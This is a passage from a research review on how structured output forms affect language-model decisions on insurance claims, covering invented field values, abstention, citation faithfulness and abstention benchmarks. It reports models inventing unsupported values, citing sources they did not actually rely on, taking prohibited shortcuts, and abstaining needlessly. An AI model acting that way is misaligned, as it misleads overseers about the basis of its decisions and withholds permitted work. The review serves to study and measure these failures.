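Z never exceeds 1, so P′ is at least as large as P. In their experiments on open models, enforcement likewise matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the reasoning doesn't change. Verma's result for Llama is compatible with the proof if the grammar changed the model's written reasoning.

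The effect of the format also depends on the size of the schema and the difficulty of the task. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard competition problems and a long schema with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% with or without the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. It scored 80.7% when asked for the same content in prose, so the longer instructions explain only 8 of the 36 points lost. Much of the rest was lost because Haiku reached its output limit before finishing, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku on competition maths, but their schema was much simpler.

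A low output limit can also make the format seem to change the score when it doesn't. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27% in free text, compared with its usual 92% or so, because the limit cut off its long reasoning before the answer.

The most consistent finding is that models do better if they reason first and then put the answer in the required format. Haiku scored 82% on Fan's problems this way, compared with 54% when it did both at once. For the open models, Lee and colleagues found that using a second request for the formatting significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

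### When the form has no value for "unknown"

Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't hold when the schema excludes the correct answer. Suppose the insurer adds a required field for the cause of the leak, with the values "sudden" and "gradual", and the plumber's report doesn't mention the cause. Constrained decoding then prevents the model from answering that the cause is unknown, just as it blocked "unclear" in the earlier example, and the record looks the same as if the plumber had established the cause.

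*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent a value when the input doesn't contain the evidence for one. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to social-media posts. They saw the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, so any specific reaction they described was invented. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a value and allowed neither. The table gives the percentage of answers with an invented reaction.

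| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

The form clearly caused GPT-5.5 to invent reactions. When the fields were required, instructing it not to infer any sentiment made no difference, though that test had only ten trials. Sonnet and most of the open models also invented reactions in prose, so the form explains much less of their behavior.

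Haiku and Opus did well in the last column mainly because they broke the schema, Haiku in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. They could do so because Usman asked for JSON without enforcing the schema. Constrained decoding would have blocked those refusals, but the experiment doesn't show what the two models would have written instead. When Usman enforced the schema on five open models, they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer did not help. In 200 trials, the open models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction.

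The type of field also matters. In a second test, GPT-5.5 received support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it invented a value for the customer's sentiment, a field with a fixed list of options. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote "no quote available" in the text field. In the insurer's record, those words would fail the quotation search and the claim would go to a person, but an invented value from a fixed list would pass. One researcher built the benchmark, generating the cases from templates and running about 40 trials per condition or fewer. The percentages are therefore rough, but a jump from 0% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

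### The cost of offering "unknown"

Models can also abstain too much. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite answer, to label as true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems. The models chose a meaningless third option such as "Cerulean" almost as often. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" changed little.

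When the researchers removed the option and asked the abstained problems again, the models answered about 66% correctly. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems all along, but this overstates the result, because guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, then

k + 0.5 · (1 − k) = 0.66

and k is 0.32. On this rough assumption, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on, and had good reason to abstain on the others. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on a separate set of problems where it was the correct answer.

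The insurer's choice between approval and denial is also two-sided, so the model will probably abstain sometimes when it doesn't need to. That takes up a reviewer's time or troubles the householder with a question. Inventing a cause is worse, because if the model writes "sudden", the insurer may pay without review. If it writes "gradual" and recommends denial, rule 3 sends the claim to a person.

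*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small text classifier that answers yes or no, or defers the decision by answering "TBD" (to be decided). Without this option to defer, its macro F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.495. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the three outcomes.

This drop follows from how the test was scored, so it doesn't show that the model's judgment got worse. Chandrasekaran converted the same outputs to yes or no without retraining the model, but the scoring still counted "TBD" as the correct answer in 32% of the 44,597 test cases, so all of those became errors. Even a model that got every other case right would have scored below 0.67. The test does show how many cases would have received a definite answer without sufficient evidence. The "TBD" option did not prevent this entirely,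 since the original model still answered yes or no in 20% of the cases that it should have deferred.

### Evidence before or after the verdict

The insurer's schema puts the evidence first so that the model cannot write a decision and then add citations to support it. That reasoning is sound, but a search found no controlled experiment that changes only the order of the evidence and the verdict. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which presents a system for logical inference, places a free-text reasoning field before each verdict as a precaution and reports no comparison with the opposite order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes the loss that Tam and colleagues found to answers written before the reasoning was complete, but it offers this as an explanation without testing field order.

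The closest evidence concerns reasoning. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of Fan's problems in free text, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call and wrote no reasoning first. But putting the answer last does not always prevent a loss. Haiku still lost 36 points with Fan's long schema, which listed the final answer after all the steps.

It is also unclear how far results about reasoning apply to evidence. A model needs intermediate steps to solve an equation, but it can copy a sentence from the plumber's report without using it to make its decision. A model with extended thinking also reasons before it writes any output, so it may decide before it reaches the first field, and the order of the fields might then make little difference.

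The insurer could run the missing experiment on several hundred closed claims, using two schemas that differ only in field order. It should compare the decisions and how often the quotations support them. Some of the claims should lack decisive evidence, because that is when a model that has already written "approve" seems most likely to cite something irrelevant.

### Choices for the insurance record

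None of these experiments used insurance claims. Most used problems with one correct answer, whereas two experienced claims handlers may disagree about a surveyor's report. Several used models much smaller than an insurer would probably choose. The experiments show that a form can change an answer, but not how large the change would be for a file of letters and photographs. The insurer also cannot assume that a result for one model holds for its successor, given how differently the three Claude models behaved in Usman's test.

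Some precautions take so little effort that they are worth adopting anyway. Every field with a fixed list of values should include one for "not established". The decision field already has "needs_information" and "human_review", but a new field for the cause of damage could easily lack an equivalent. The evidence should also stay before the decision in the output, since keeping it there takes no extra work.

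The model should also be able to reason before it starts the record, through extended thinking or in a separate first request, and its output limit should leave room for both the reasoning and the record. A separate request roughly doubles the number of tokens, so it is worthwhile only if it improves decisions on the insurer's own claims. If the insurer uses one, the validator must check quotations against the claim file, not the model's notes from the first request. The record should leave out fields that neither the software nor a reviewer uses, because long forms did the most harm in Fan's tests.

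Before launch, the insurer should run the finished system on a set of complete claims, then run it again on the same claims with the deciding document removed from each. Most abstentions in the first run are needless, and most approvals or denials in the second are unfounded. Measuring the share of records that fit the schema would not reveal either problem, because all of these records fit it.

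## Experiments on whether the stated evidence is real, sufficient and used

The record for the kitchen-sink claim cites a policy clause and a sentence from the plumber's report. A checker can test those citations in four ways, each harder than the last.

| Test | Measure | Result for the kitchen-sink claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Citation validity (share of cited items that exist) | 2 of 2 |
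| Support | Share of cited items that, once read, bear out the claim attached to them | 2 of 2 |
| Sufficiency | Share of records whose cited items would justify the decision without any other material | Fails, because neither item shows that the repair costs 3,200 euros |
| Reliance | Share of reruns without a cited item in which the decision and citations change as they should | Unknown until someone reruns the claim |

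The record satisfies the insurer's first rule, but it cites no evidence for the cost. The model left out the repair estimate, which was in the file.

### Existence

Models rarely invent sources when they are given documents to cite. In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), models explained credit-card recommendations using a supplied set of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited one nonexistent item in 150 explanations, and GPT-4o-mini cited six.

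Models that search the web also do fairly well at citing real sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports, and more than 94% of the links from the strongest ones worked. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, found that nearly all cited sources existed. The exception was the model GLM-5.1, which invented mainly clinical trial registration numbers.

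The insurer's validator can apply this test to every record at almost no cost.

### Support

Results are much worse when someone checks the citations against their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the strongest models cited relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of their citations were factually accurate. *OpenBioRQ* checked 4,649 citations that existed and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public search engines and research tools, put citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes higher figures from another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search.

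An insurer can probably expect better results, because its model reads a few documents about one leak instead of searching the web. But part of the spread comes from the checkers, which are usually language models. In *OpenBioRQ*, one judge model marked 15.9% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while Claude Opus marked 10.6% of the same citations.

A checker can also perform better in testing than in use. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a threshold that caught 90% of bad citations when these paired a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. The insurer should therefore test its checker on realistic mistakes, such as a quotation that stops just before an exception, because a sentence from somebody else's car claim would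 be too easy to catch. The checker also has to read the whole document, since cutting sources short inflates the unsupported rate several times over, according to the same study.

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, tested four models as checkers of scientific claims. Each model received a claim and the abstract of the cited paper, and had to answer "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". On 565 claims, GPT-5.4 recognised 81% of the cases with too little information, but it also answered "not enough information" for a third of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 56% of the cases with too little information and labelled 34% of them as supported. The older GPT-4 was the most balanced of the four.

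At the insurer, a checker like GPT-5.4 would send sound claims to a reviewer, while one like Sonnet would let claims be paid based on unsupported quotations.

Sadeghi and colleagues combined two models to get around this. GPT-5.4 reads the abstract first. If it answers "not enough information", the software retrieves the most relevant passages from the full paper and GPT-4 decides. The system settled 67% of the test claims on the abstract alone. Its overall accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 82.2% for the best single model that saw only abstracts and 82.4% for the best one that could also use the full papers. The test set had only 91 claims, so the gain is about four claims. The contradicted claims were also artificial, because GPT-3.5 produced them by negating real ones.

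An insurer could copy the design by checking the quotation first and reading the plumber's whole report only if the quotation is inconclusive. But a misleading quotation looks conclusive. If the plumber wrote "the joint failed under pressure" and then "after months of slow leakage", a checker that saw only the first part would not read the second.

### Sufficiency

Each citation can support its own claim and still leave the decision unjustified, as the missing estimate shows. Little research tests whether the cited evidence is sufficient to justify the decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) defines a measure that closely resembles the insurer's first rule. It checks whether the main reasons for a decision are supported by at least one policy item and one item from the case, but the paper reports no results for it.

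Gupta's experiment comes closer. A conventional optimisation program chose one to three credit cards for an invented customer, and a language model explained the choice. The model had to break its explanation into claims and declare, for each one, its type and the evidence IDs, names and numbers it used. VerityGate, the checking program, then passed each claim through four gates:

| Gate | Condition for passing |
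|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Every cited ID exists in the program's output |
| 2. Names | Every declared card, spending category or currency is on the list of permitted names |
| 3. Numbers | Every declared number exactly matches a permitted string of characters |
| 4. Evidence type | The claim cites the kind of evidence that its type requires |

Only the fourth gate concerns sufficiency. It requires claims to cite particular kinds of evidence. For example, a claim that a card is worth its annual fee must cite the calculation of when the fee pays for itself. A claim about switching cards at a spending cap must cite both evidence that the customer reaches the cap and evidence of how the spending is divided between cards. Passing this gate is necessary but does not prove that a claim is supported, because a claim can cite the right kinds of evidence and still misread them.

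Gupta used 50 customer profiles, three goals and three models, which makes 450 combinations. Each model explained each case twice, once with the full evidence and once with only a short summary, for 900 explanations in all. Gupta then repeated the whole set with one repair attempt, in which the model saw its errors and could rewrite its claims. These are the results with full evidence:

| Model | Claims that passed, before repair | After repair | Passing claims per explanation, before | After |
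|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Before repair, the program rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. Most of the rejected claims cited real evidence of the wrong type, so these figures are not hallucination rates. In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the fourth gate cited something. The prompt labelled each evidence item with its type but didn't specify which type each claim needed, so a model could make a true claim, cite a real item and still have the claim rejected.

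The third gate compared numbers as text, so 2400.0 failed to match 2400.00. GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors before repair include errors of this kind, but Gupta doesn't say how many.

The program could also miss real errors, because it checked only the declared fields. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but the claim passed because the model had left the declared lists of names and numbers empty. The insurer's validator can miss errors in the same way if the record includes a free-text explanation.

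Small studies with human raters gave mixed results. On 25 claims that tested the first three gates, the majority of three raters agreed with the program only about half the time. All three raters disagreed with it on four claims, mostly over number formats. The majority agreed with the fourth gate's rejection of 22 out of 25 claims, which suggests that the type rules were at least reasonable.

The repair prompt listed up to ten specific errors, including any type rule the model had broken. After one repair, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate rose by 8.3 percentage points and Sonnet's by 2.2, while Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A second repair attempt did not clearly improve Sonnet's rate. Wrong evidence types were involved in 97% to 100% of the failures that remained after one repair, depending on the model, so telling a model which rule it had broken evidently did not fix the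 problem.

The pass rate can also rise while the number of verified claims falls. Sonnet's pass rate went up after repair, but the customer received fewer verified claims. Dividing the passing claims by the pass rate shows that Sonnet wrote about 13.7 claims per explanation before repair and 12.3 after it. A model could reach 100% by making a single safe claim. Without any repair, GPT-4o-mini had a higher pass rate when given only the summary (26.1%) than when given all the evidence (19.7%), but it produced fewer passing claims (1.29 instead of 1.60). Reports of the pass rate should therefore include the number of passing claims.

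The insurer can improve on Gupta's set-up by stating its evidence rules in the prompt and building them into the schema. Its schema already has separate lists for policy evidence and file evidence. A third required list for evidence of the cost would have made the model cite something for the 3,200 euros. The validator can then check that the cited document is an estimate.

Gupta also asked GPT-4o which explanation was more useful, the one that had passed through the gates or the unchecked one written from the summary. It judged 150 pairs, each in both orders. It chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and changed its verdict when the order changed in 66% of the pairs. On average it preferred the unchecked text. The judge had no access to the evidence, so the experiment did not test how well a model can check a quotation against a source. These results are a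 good reason not to choose between two versions of a claims system by asking a model which letter reads better.

These results come from one researcher, one subject and three models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. How the rates can mislead matters more than their exact values.

### Reliance

The householder's record could pass all three tests so far even if the model ignored the plumber's evidence. Language models are trained on many insurance policies, and most home policies cover sudden leaks. A model could approve the claim on that basis and then look for a sentence to quote.

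Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If the model answers from memory and then attaches a matching source, they call it post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the text can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the input and running the model again, not just reading the record.

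Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a large model trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different document and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered document when it came from a random source, and 57% cited it when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited.

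Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three further models, trained from the same base to give correct answers, did no better.

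Khan and Bhuyan's main contribution is a control. They measured how often the model cited the document without the added words and subtracted that rate from the rate with them. In one version of the test, the model cited the altered document in 79% to 90% of cases, but the rate without the added words was 100% because the researchers had chosen documents that the model was already citing for another sentence.

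They also concede that the main result has an innocent explanation. Once the four words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites the summary is arguably obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored its sources.

**Changing the facts.** Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct method, replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the supplied passages. A model that answers from memory should then report the true fact instead of the false one. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as answers taken from the passages.

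A standard support checker could not distinguish the two groups. Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model working from memory picks a source that agrees with that memory. That explanation fits normal use, where memory and source usually agree, but it fits their experiment less well. The edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, and the checker, a small language model, missed the contradictions. A plain text search for the date would have caught them.

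The rates also depend on the size of the edit. One 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. Answering from memory is reasonable when the given date is absurd, so the higher rate may partly reflect good judgment.

For the insurer, there is a greater risk that the model will rely on memory for the policy than for the claim file, because it may well have memorised standard policy terms or last year's limits but cannot have memorised details about this householder's plumber. The insurer can test this by changing a limit in the policy text and checking whether the decision reflects the new limit.

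**Changing the authority.** The experiments so far concern single facts. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whole decisions. They gave open models the facts of human rights cases and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models nearly always named the article they were asked about, but their verdicts changed in only 31% to 59% of cases.

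An unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, because a state can violate both articles or neither. Verdicts can also change by accident, as 14% to 23% did when the researchers only reworded the question. Each figure rests on about 30 cases, so the differences between models mean little. In another of their tests, the models had to pick the holding that a cited case stood for, and replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22% of the answers. But the surrounding text stayed the same, and a careful lawyer might also have answered from it.

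**Removing the evidence.** Torres and colleagues studied the situation closest to the insurer's. Their system sorts bank alerts about possible money laundering into dismiss, monitor or escalate, and returns a structured record with evidence IDs and separate fields for contradicting and missing evidence. To test whether the model relied on the evidence it cited, they removed an important cited item and ran the case again. The model passed if it stopped citing the item and adjusted its reasoning or decision in the expected direction.

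| System | Citation validity | Support | Correct response to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieved evidence | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the counterfactual checks, the model names small changes to the case that should alter its decision, such as removing a suspicious counterparty. A separate rule system or scoring model confirms that the change matters, and the software then runs the model on the changed case to see whether its reasons and citations change accordingly.

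The second row of the table matters to anyone who relies on a validator, because with retrieved evidence 96% of citations were real, yet the model responded correctly to the removal of evidence in only 57% of cases. The other experiments make this gap between real citations and reliance plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. The data are synthetic, and the paper is a preprint that doesn't name the models, gives no confidence intervals, and refers readers to a section on the removal protocol that it doesn't contain. "Support" means only that the cited item contains the names and numbers in the sentence, which is easier to achieve than real support. The improvement from 0.57 to 0.76 may also be partly circular, because the counterfactual checks include removing evidence, as the test does.

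### What removing the plumber's report can prove

The insurer can run the same test on the kitchen-sink claim. It deletes the plumber's report from the file, leaves everything else alone, and runs the model again. It should run the model by itself, because if other software checks the list of documents first, the test will measure that software. There are four likely results:

| Result without the report | What it suggests |
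|---|---|
| The model asks for a report on the cause | The expected response under rule 2 |
| It approves and still quotes the report | The quotation now has no source, and the validator will reject it |
| It approves and quotes something else | The decision didn't need the report, or another document contains the same information |
| It recommends denial | The report mattered, but the model treated missing evidence as evidence against the householder |

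A model can detect that a required document is missing without using the document's content, so the expected response to a missing document doesn't show that the model uses that content. A better test keeps the plumber's report in the file but changes "no sign of earlier leakage" to "signs of leakage over several months". If the model still approves, it either didn't use the plumber's finding or gave it too little weight.

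The edit has to cover every place where the fact appears. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but forgot their titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. The altered file also has to be believable. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model in their study (14 billion parameters) reported the false value but gave a warning that the source looked wrong. A stronger model might well detect that a report of slow damage doesn't fit the photographs, and sending the claim to a person would then be correct.

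**Redundant evidence.** Suppose a surveyor also examined the sink and found a sudden break. If the model approves when either report shows a sudden cause, removing just one report won't change its decision. Each report then looks irrelevant, although the model relies on having at least one of them. The insurer has to remove both together to see the effect. With n documents there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to remove, or 31 for five documents, so it makes sense to remove only groups that establish the same fact.

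*ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer with two correct citations. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Some of those seven may have affected the model without containing any evidence for the answer. The insurer should therefore also test removing an irrelevant document of similar length, such as a letter about the householder's change of address. If that changes the decision just as often, the effect of removing the plumber's report doesn't show that the model relied on the plumber's findings.

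**Variation between runs.** A model can give different answers to the same file. If it approves the full file in 90% of runs, two runs of that identical file will disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A single comparison would then show a "change" 18% of the time with nothing removed. The remedy is to repeat both versions and compare the rates:

effect = P(approve | full file) − P(approve | report removed)

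If the model approves 18 of 20 runs with the report and 4 of 20 without it, the effect is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.11, which chance does not plausibly explain. If it approves 18 and 16, the effect is 0.10 with the same standard error, and the insurer has learned almost nothing. Setting the model to always pick the most probable token reduces the variation between runs, but the result may not apply to the live system if it uses different settings.

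Testing one document in one claim by removal takes forty runs, which is too many for daily use, so the test is better suited to a sample of claims than to every record. Methods that need less computation can't yet replace it. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting when a model answers from memory, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that measure how much less likely the answer becomes when a passage is removed scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best method, which compares the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79, and the researchers consider even that too inaccurate to act on. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which an insurer using a commercial model may not have.

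## Benchmarks on flagging missing evidence, asking for information and refusing

An insurer that deletes the plumber's report from a test claim knows the right response, because it removed the evidence itself. A benchmark needs a correct response for each of hundreds or thousands of cases, and its scores are only as reliable as the method used to determine those responses.

### How a benchmark knows that abstaining was right

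The easiest way to create a test case is to take a question with a known answer and delete information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with standard maths and science problems by removing everything before the final question. A word problem about a shop's stock might become "How many are left?" No expert has to judge such a case, but a model that memorised the original problem could still give the original answer.

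Deleting information leaves obvious gaps, but a claim file missing one of its ten documents looks nearly complete. A missing fact is also only one reason to abstain, so Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets, most of them by other researchers, and sorted the questions by the reason for abstaining. The table adds an insurance equivalent for each reason.

| Reason to abstain | Equivalent at the insurer |
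|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | The plumber and surveyor disagree, and nobody kept the joint |
| False premise | The householder asks when a payment will arrive that nobody approved |
| Outdated knowledge | The model remembers last year's limit |
| Matter of opinion | The householder asks whether the new floor is as attractive as the old one |
| Missing context | The file has no repair estimate |
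| Unclear intent | The householder writes "please sort out my policy" |

When a benchmark uses real case files, someone has to decide what each file can prove. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, the medical benchmark with two indeterminate verdicts, clinicians wrote rules on which evidence each verdict requires. Three models voted on the reference verdict for each of the 750 cases. They all agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. In the other 11, they gave three different verdicts, and clinicians chose the verdict.

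When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, a clinician would dispute about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases gave the same verdict in 80% of them. In both checks, the clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the patient records, so they could easily miss evidence that all three models had missed.

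### Two errors

A system can decide when it should abstain, or abstain when it could decide. Chatrath and colleagues call these over-commitment and over-abstention, and define them as

over-commitment = cases wrongly given a yes or no / all cases that call for abstention

over-abstention = cases wrongly given an indeterminate verdict / all cases with a definite answer

A system over-commits if it approves the kitchen-sink claim without a repair estimate, and over-abstains if it asks the householder for an estimate that is already in her file. A benchmark has to report both rates, because a system can reduce over-abstention to zero by always answering, or over-commitment to zero by never answering.

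### Sixteen systems on 750 patient cases

Chatrath and colleagues took their cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from one large teaching hospital. The cases cover 25 scenarios, with 30 patients each. One is about whether staff gave the treatments for dangerously high potassium in the right order, and another is about whether the medicines on the discharge list match those the patient took at home.

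Each system consists of a model and the software that runs it. The systems have to search the patient's laboratory values, notes and orders with logged tools, and find the relevant rules in a fixed collection of clinical guidelines. A system can therefore report data as missing because it didn't look for them. The table gives percentages, and the last column excludes correct verdicts that involved a prohibited shortcut.

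| Model | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9 | 38.0 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 57.9 |
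| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1 | 36.7 | 11.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7 | 52.0 | 7.8 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7 | 40.7 | 9.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8 | 39.3 | 16.5 | 60.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5 | 52.7 | 10.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4 | 52.7 | 12.2 | 56.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 10.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 53.1 |

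Over-commitment was the higher of the two rates for all 16 systems, and four systems decided more than half of the cases in which they should have abstained. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little.

This conclusion needs some care because the two rates have different denominators. Of the cases, 150 called for abstention and 600 had a definite answer. Claude Opus 5 wrongly decided 48 of the 150 and wrongly abstained on 63 of the 600, so it returned 165 indeterminate verdicts, 15 more than the reference. By the same arithmetic, seven of the 16 systems abstained too often overall. Their main problem is abstaining on the wrong cases. In a subset of 148 cases, 53 of which called for abstention, every system made more unfounded decisions than wrong abstentions.

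The mix of cases matters just as much to an insurer. Suppose 5% of its claims lack decisive evidence and Opus 5's error rates apply to them all. Out of 1,000 claims, the model would decide 16 of the 50 incomplete ones and abstain on about 100 of the 950 complete ones. Roughly three in four of its abstentions would therefore be unnecessary.

The systems also struggled to identify the reason for abstaining. Depending on the system, 46% to 67% of "lack of data" verdicts were correct, as were 26% to 65% of "medically ambiguous" verdicts. Clearer instructions may help systems recognise ambiguity. When Chatrath and colleagues revised the prompt's guidance on it, the systems recognised about three times as many ambiguous cases, though overall accuracy stayed the same. They don't report exact figures because they ran this test on an earlier version of the benchmark.

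Asking the same model again is a poor way to find its errors. Five systems were each run three times on the 148-case subset, and on 14% to 21% of the cases they gave the same wrong verdict every time.

An average over all scenarios is also a poor guide to performance on any one of them. Average accuracy was 92% for judging whether treatment in a patient's last days matched their recorded wishes, but 37% for scoring the severity of pneumonia. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first, or tied for first, on at least one scenario. An insurer should therefore measure accuracy on water, fire and theft claims separately.

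Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in showing that accuracy alone is an inadequate test. Two of the models that voted on the reference verdicts, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested, and GPT-5.5 came first. They had the full rules for each scenario when voting, but the tested systems saw only the question. The cases and code hadn't been released when the paper appeared, so outsiders couldn't yet check the results.

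### Correct verdicts from bad investigations

The last column of the table comes from the check of logged steps. For this check, clinicians listed four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited shortcuts per scenario. If a system's report describes a step that doesn't appear in its log, the judge model relies on the log.

Prohibited shortcuts lowered GPT-5.5's score by 4.8 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 14.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the lowest over-commitment rate, so a system can be comparatively good at abstaining and still investigate badly. Small differences in this column mean little, because a panel of five judge models disagreed on about 16% of the criteria.

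In one case, a patient with cirrhosis was admitted with confusion and fluid in the abdomen, and the systems had to determine the cause of the confusion. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection, and the reference verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway. Seven of them claimed that there was no infection, which was a prohibited shortcut without the test.

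Only GPT-5.6 Sol properly flagged the missing investigation, and it still answered "no" with 88% confidence. The three systems that gave the correct verdict met none of the required criteria. One of them gave a confidence of 95%, and another 0%.

The insurer's validator could catch an error like Sol's because it rejects an approval that also lists missing documents. It should apply the same check to denials. Both checks work only if the model lists missing documents in the field for missing items instead of mentioning them in an explanation.

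The systems rarely invented sources. On average, at least 98.5% of the record numbers a system cited were among those it had retrieved, and the cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of its claims. But the systems cited only 41% to 70% of the guidelines that governed each case. A decision on an insurance claim can fail in the same way if it cites the clause on sudden leaks but omits the clause with the exclusions.

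### Do reasoning models abstain less?

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning versions recognised 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average. The drop also occurred in maths and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Longer reasoning raised accuracy further but generally didn't improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, and sometimes they invented the missing facts. In one example, a maths model fills in a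 number missing from the problem.

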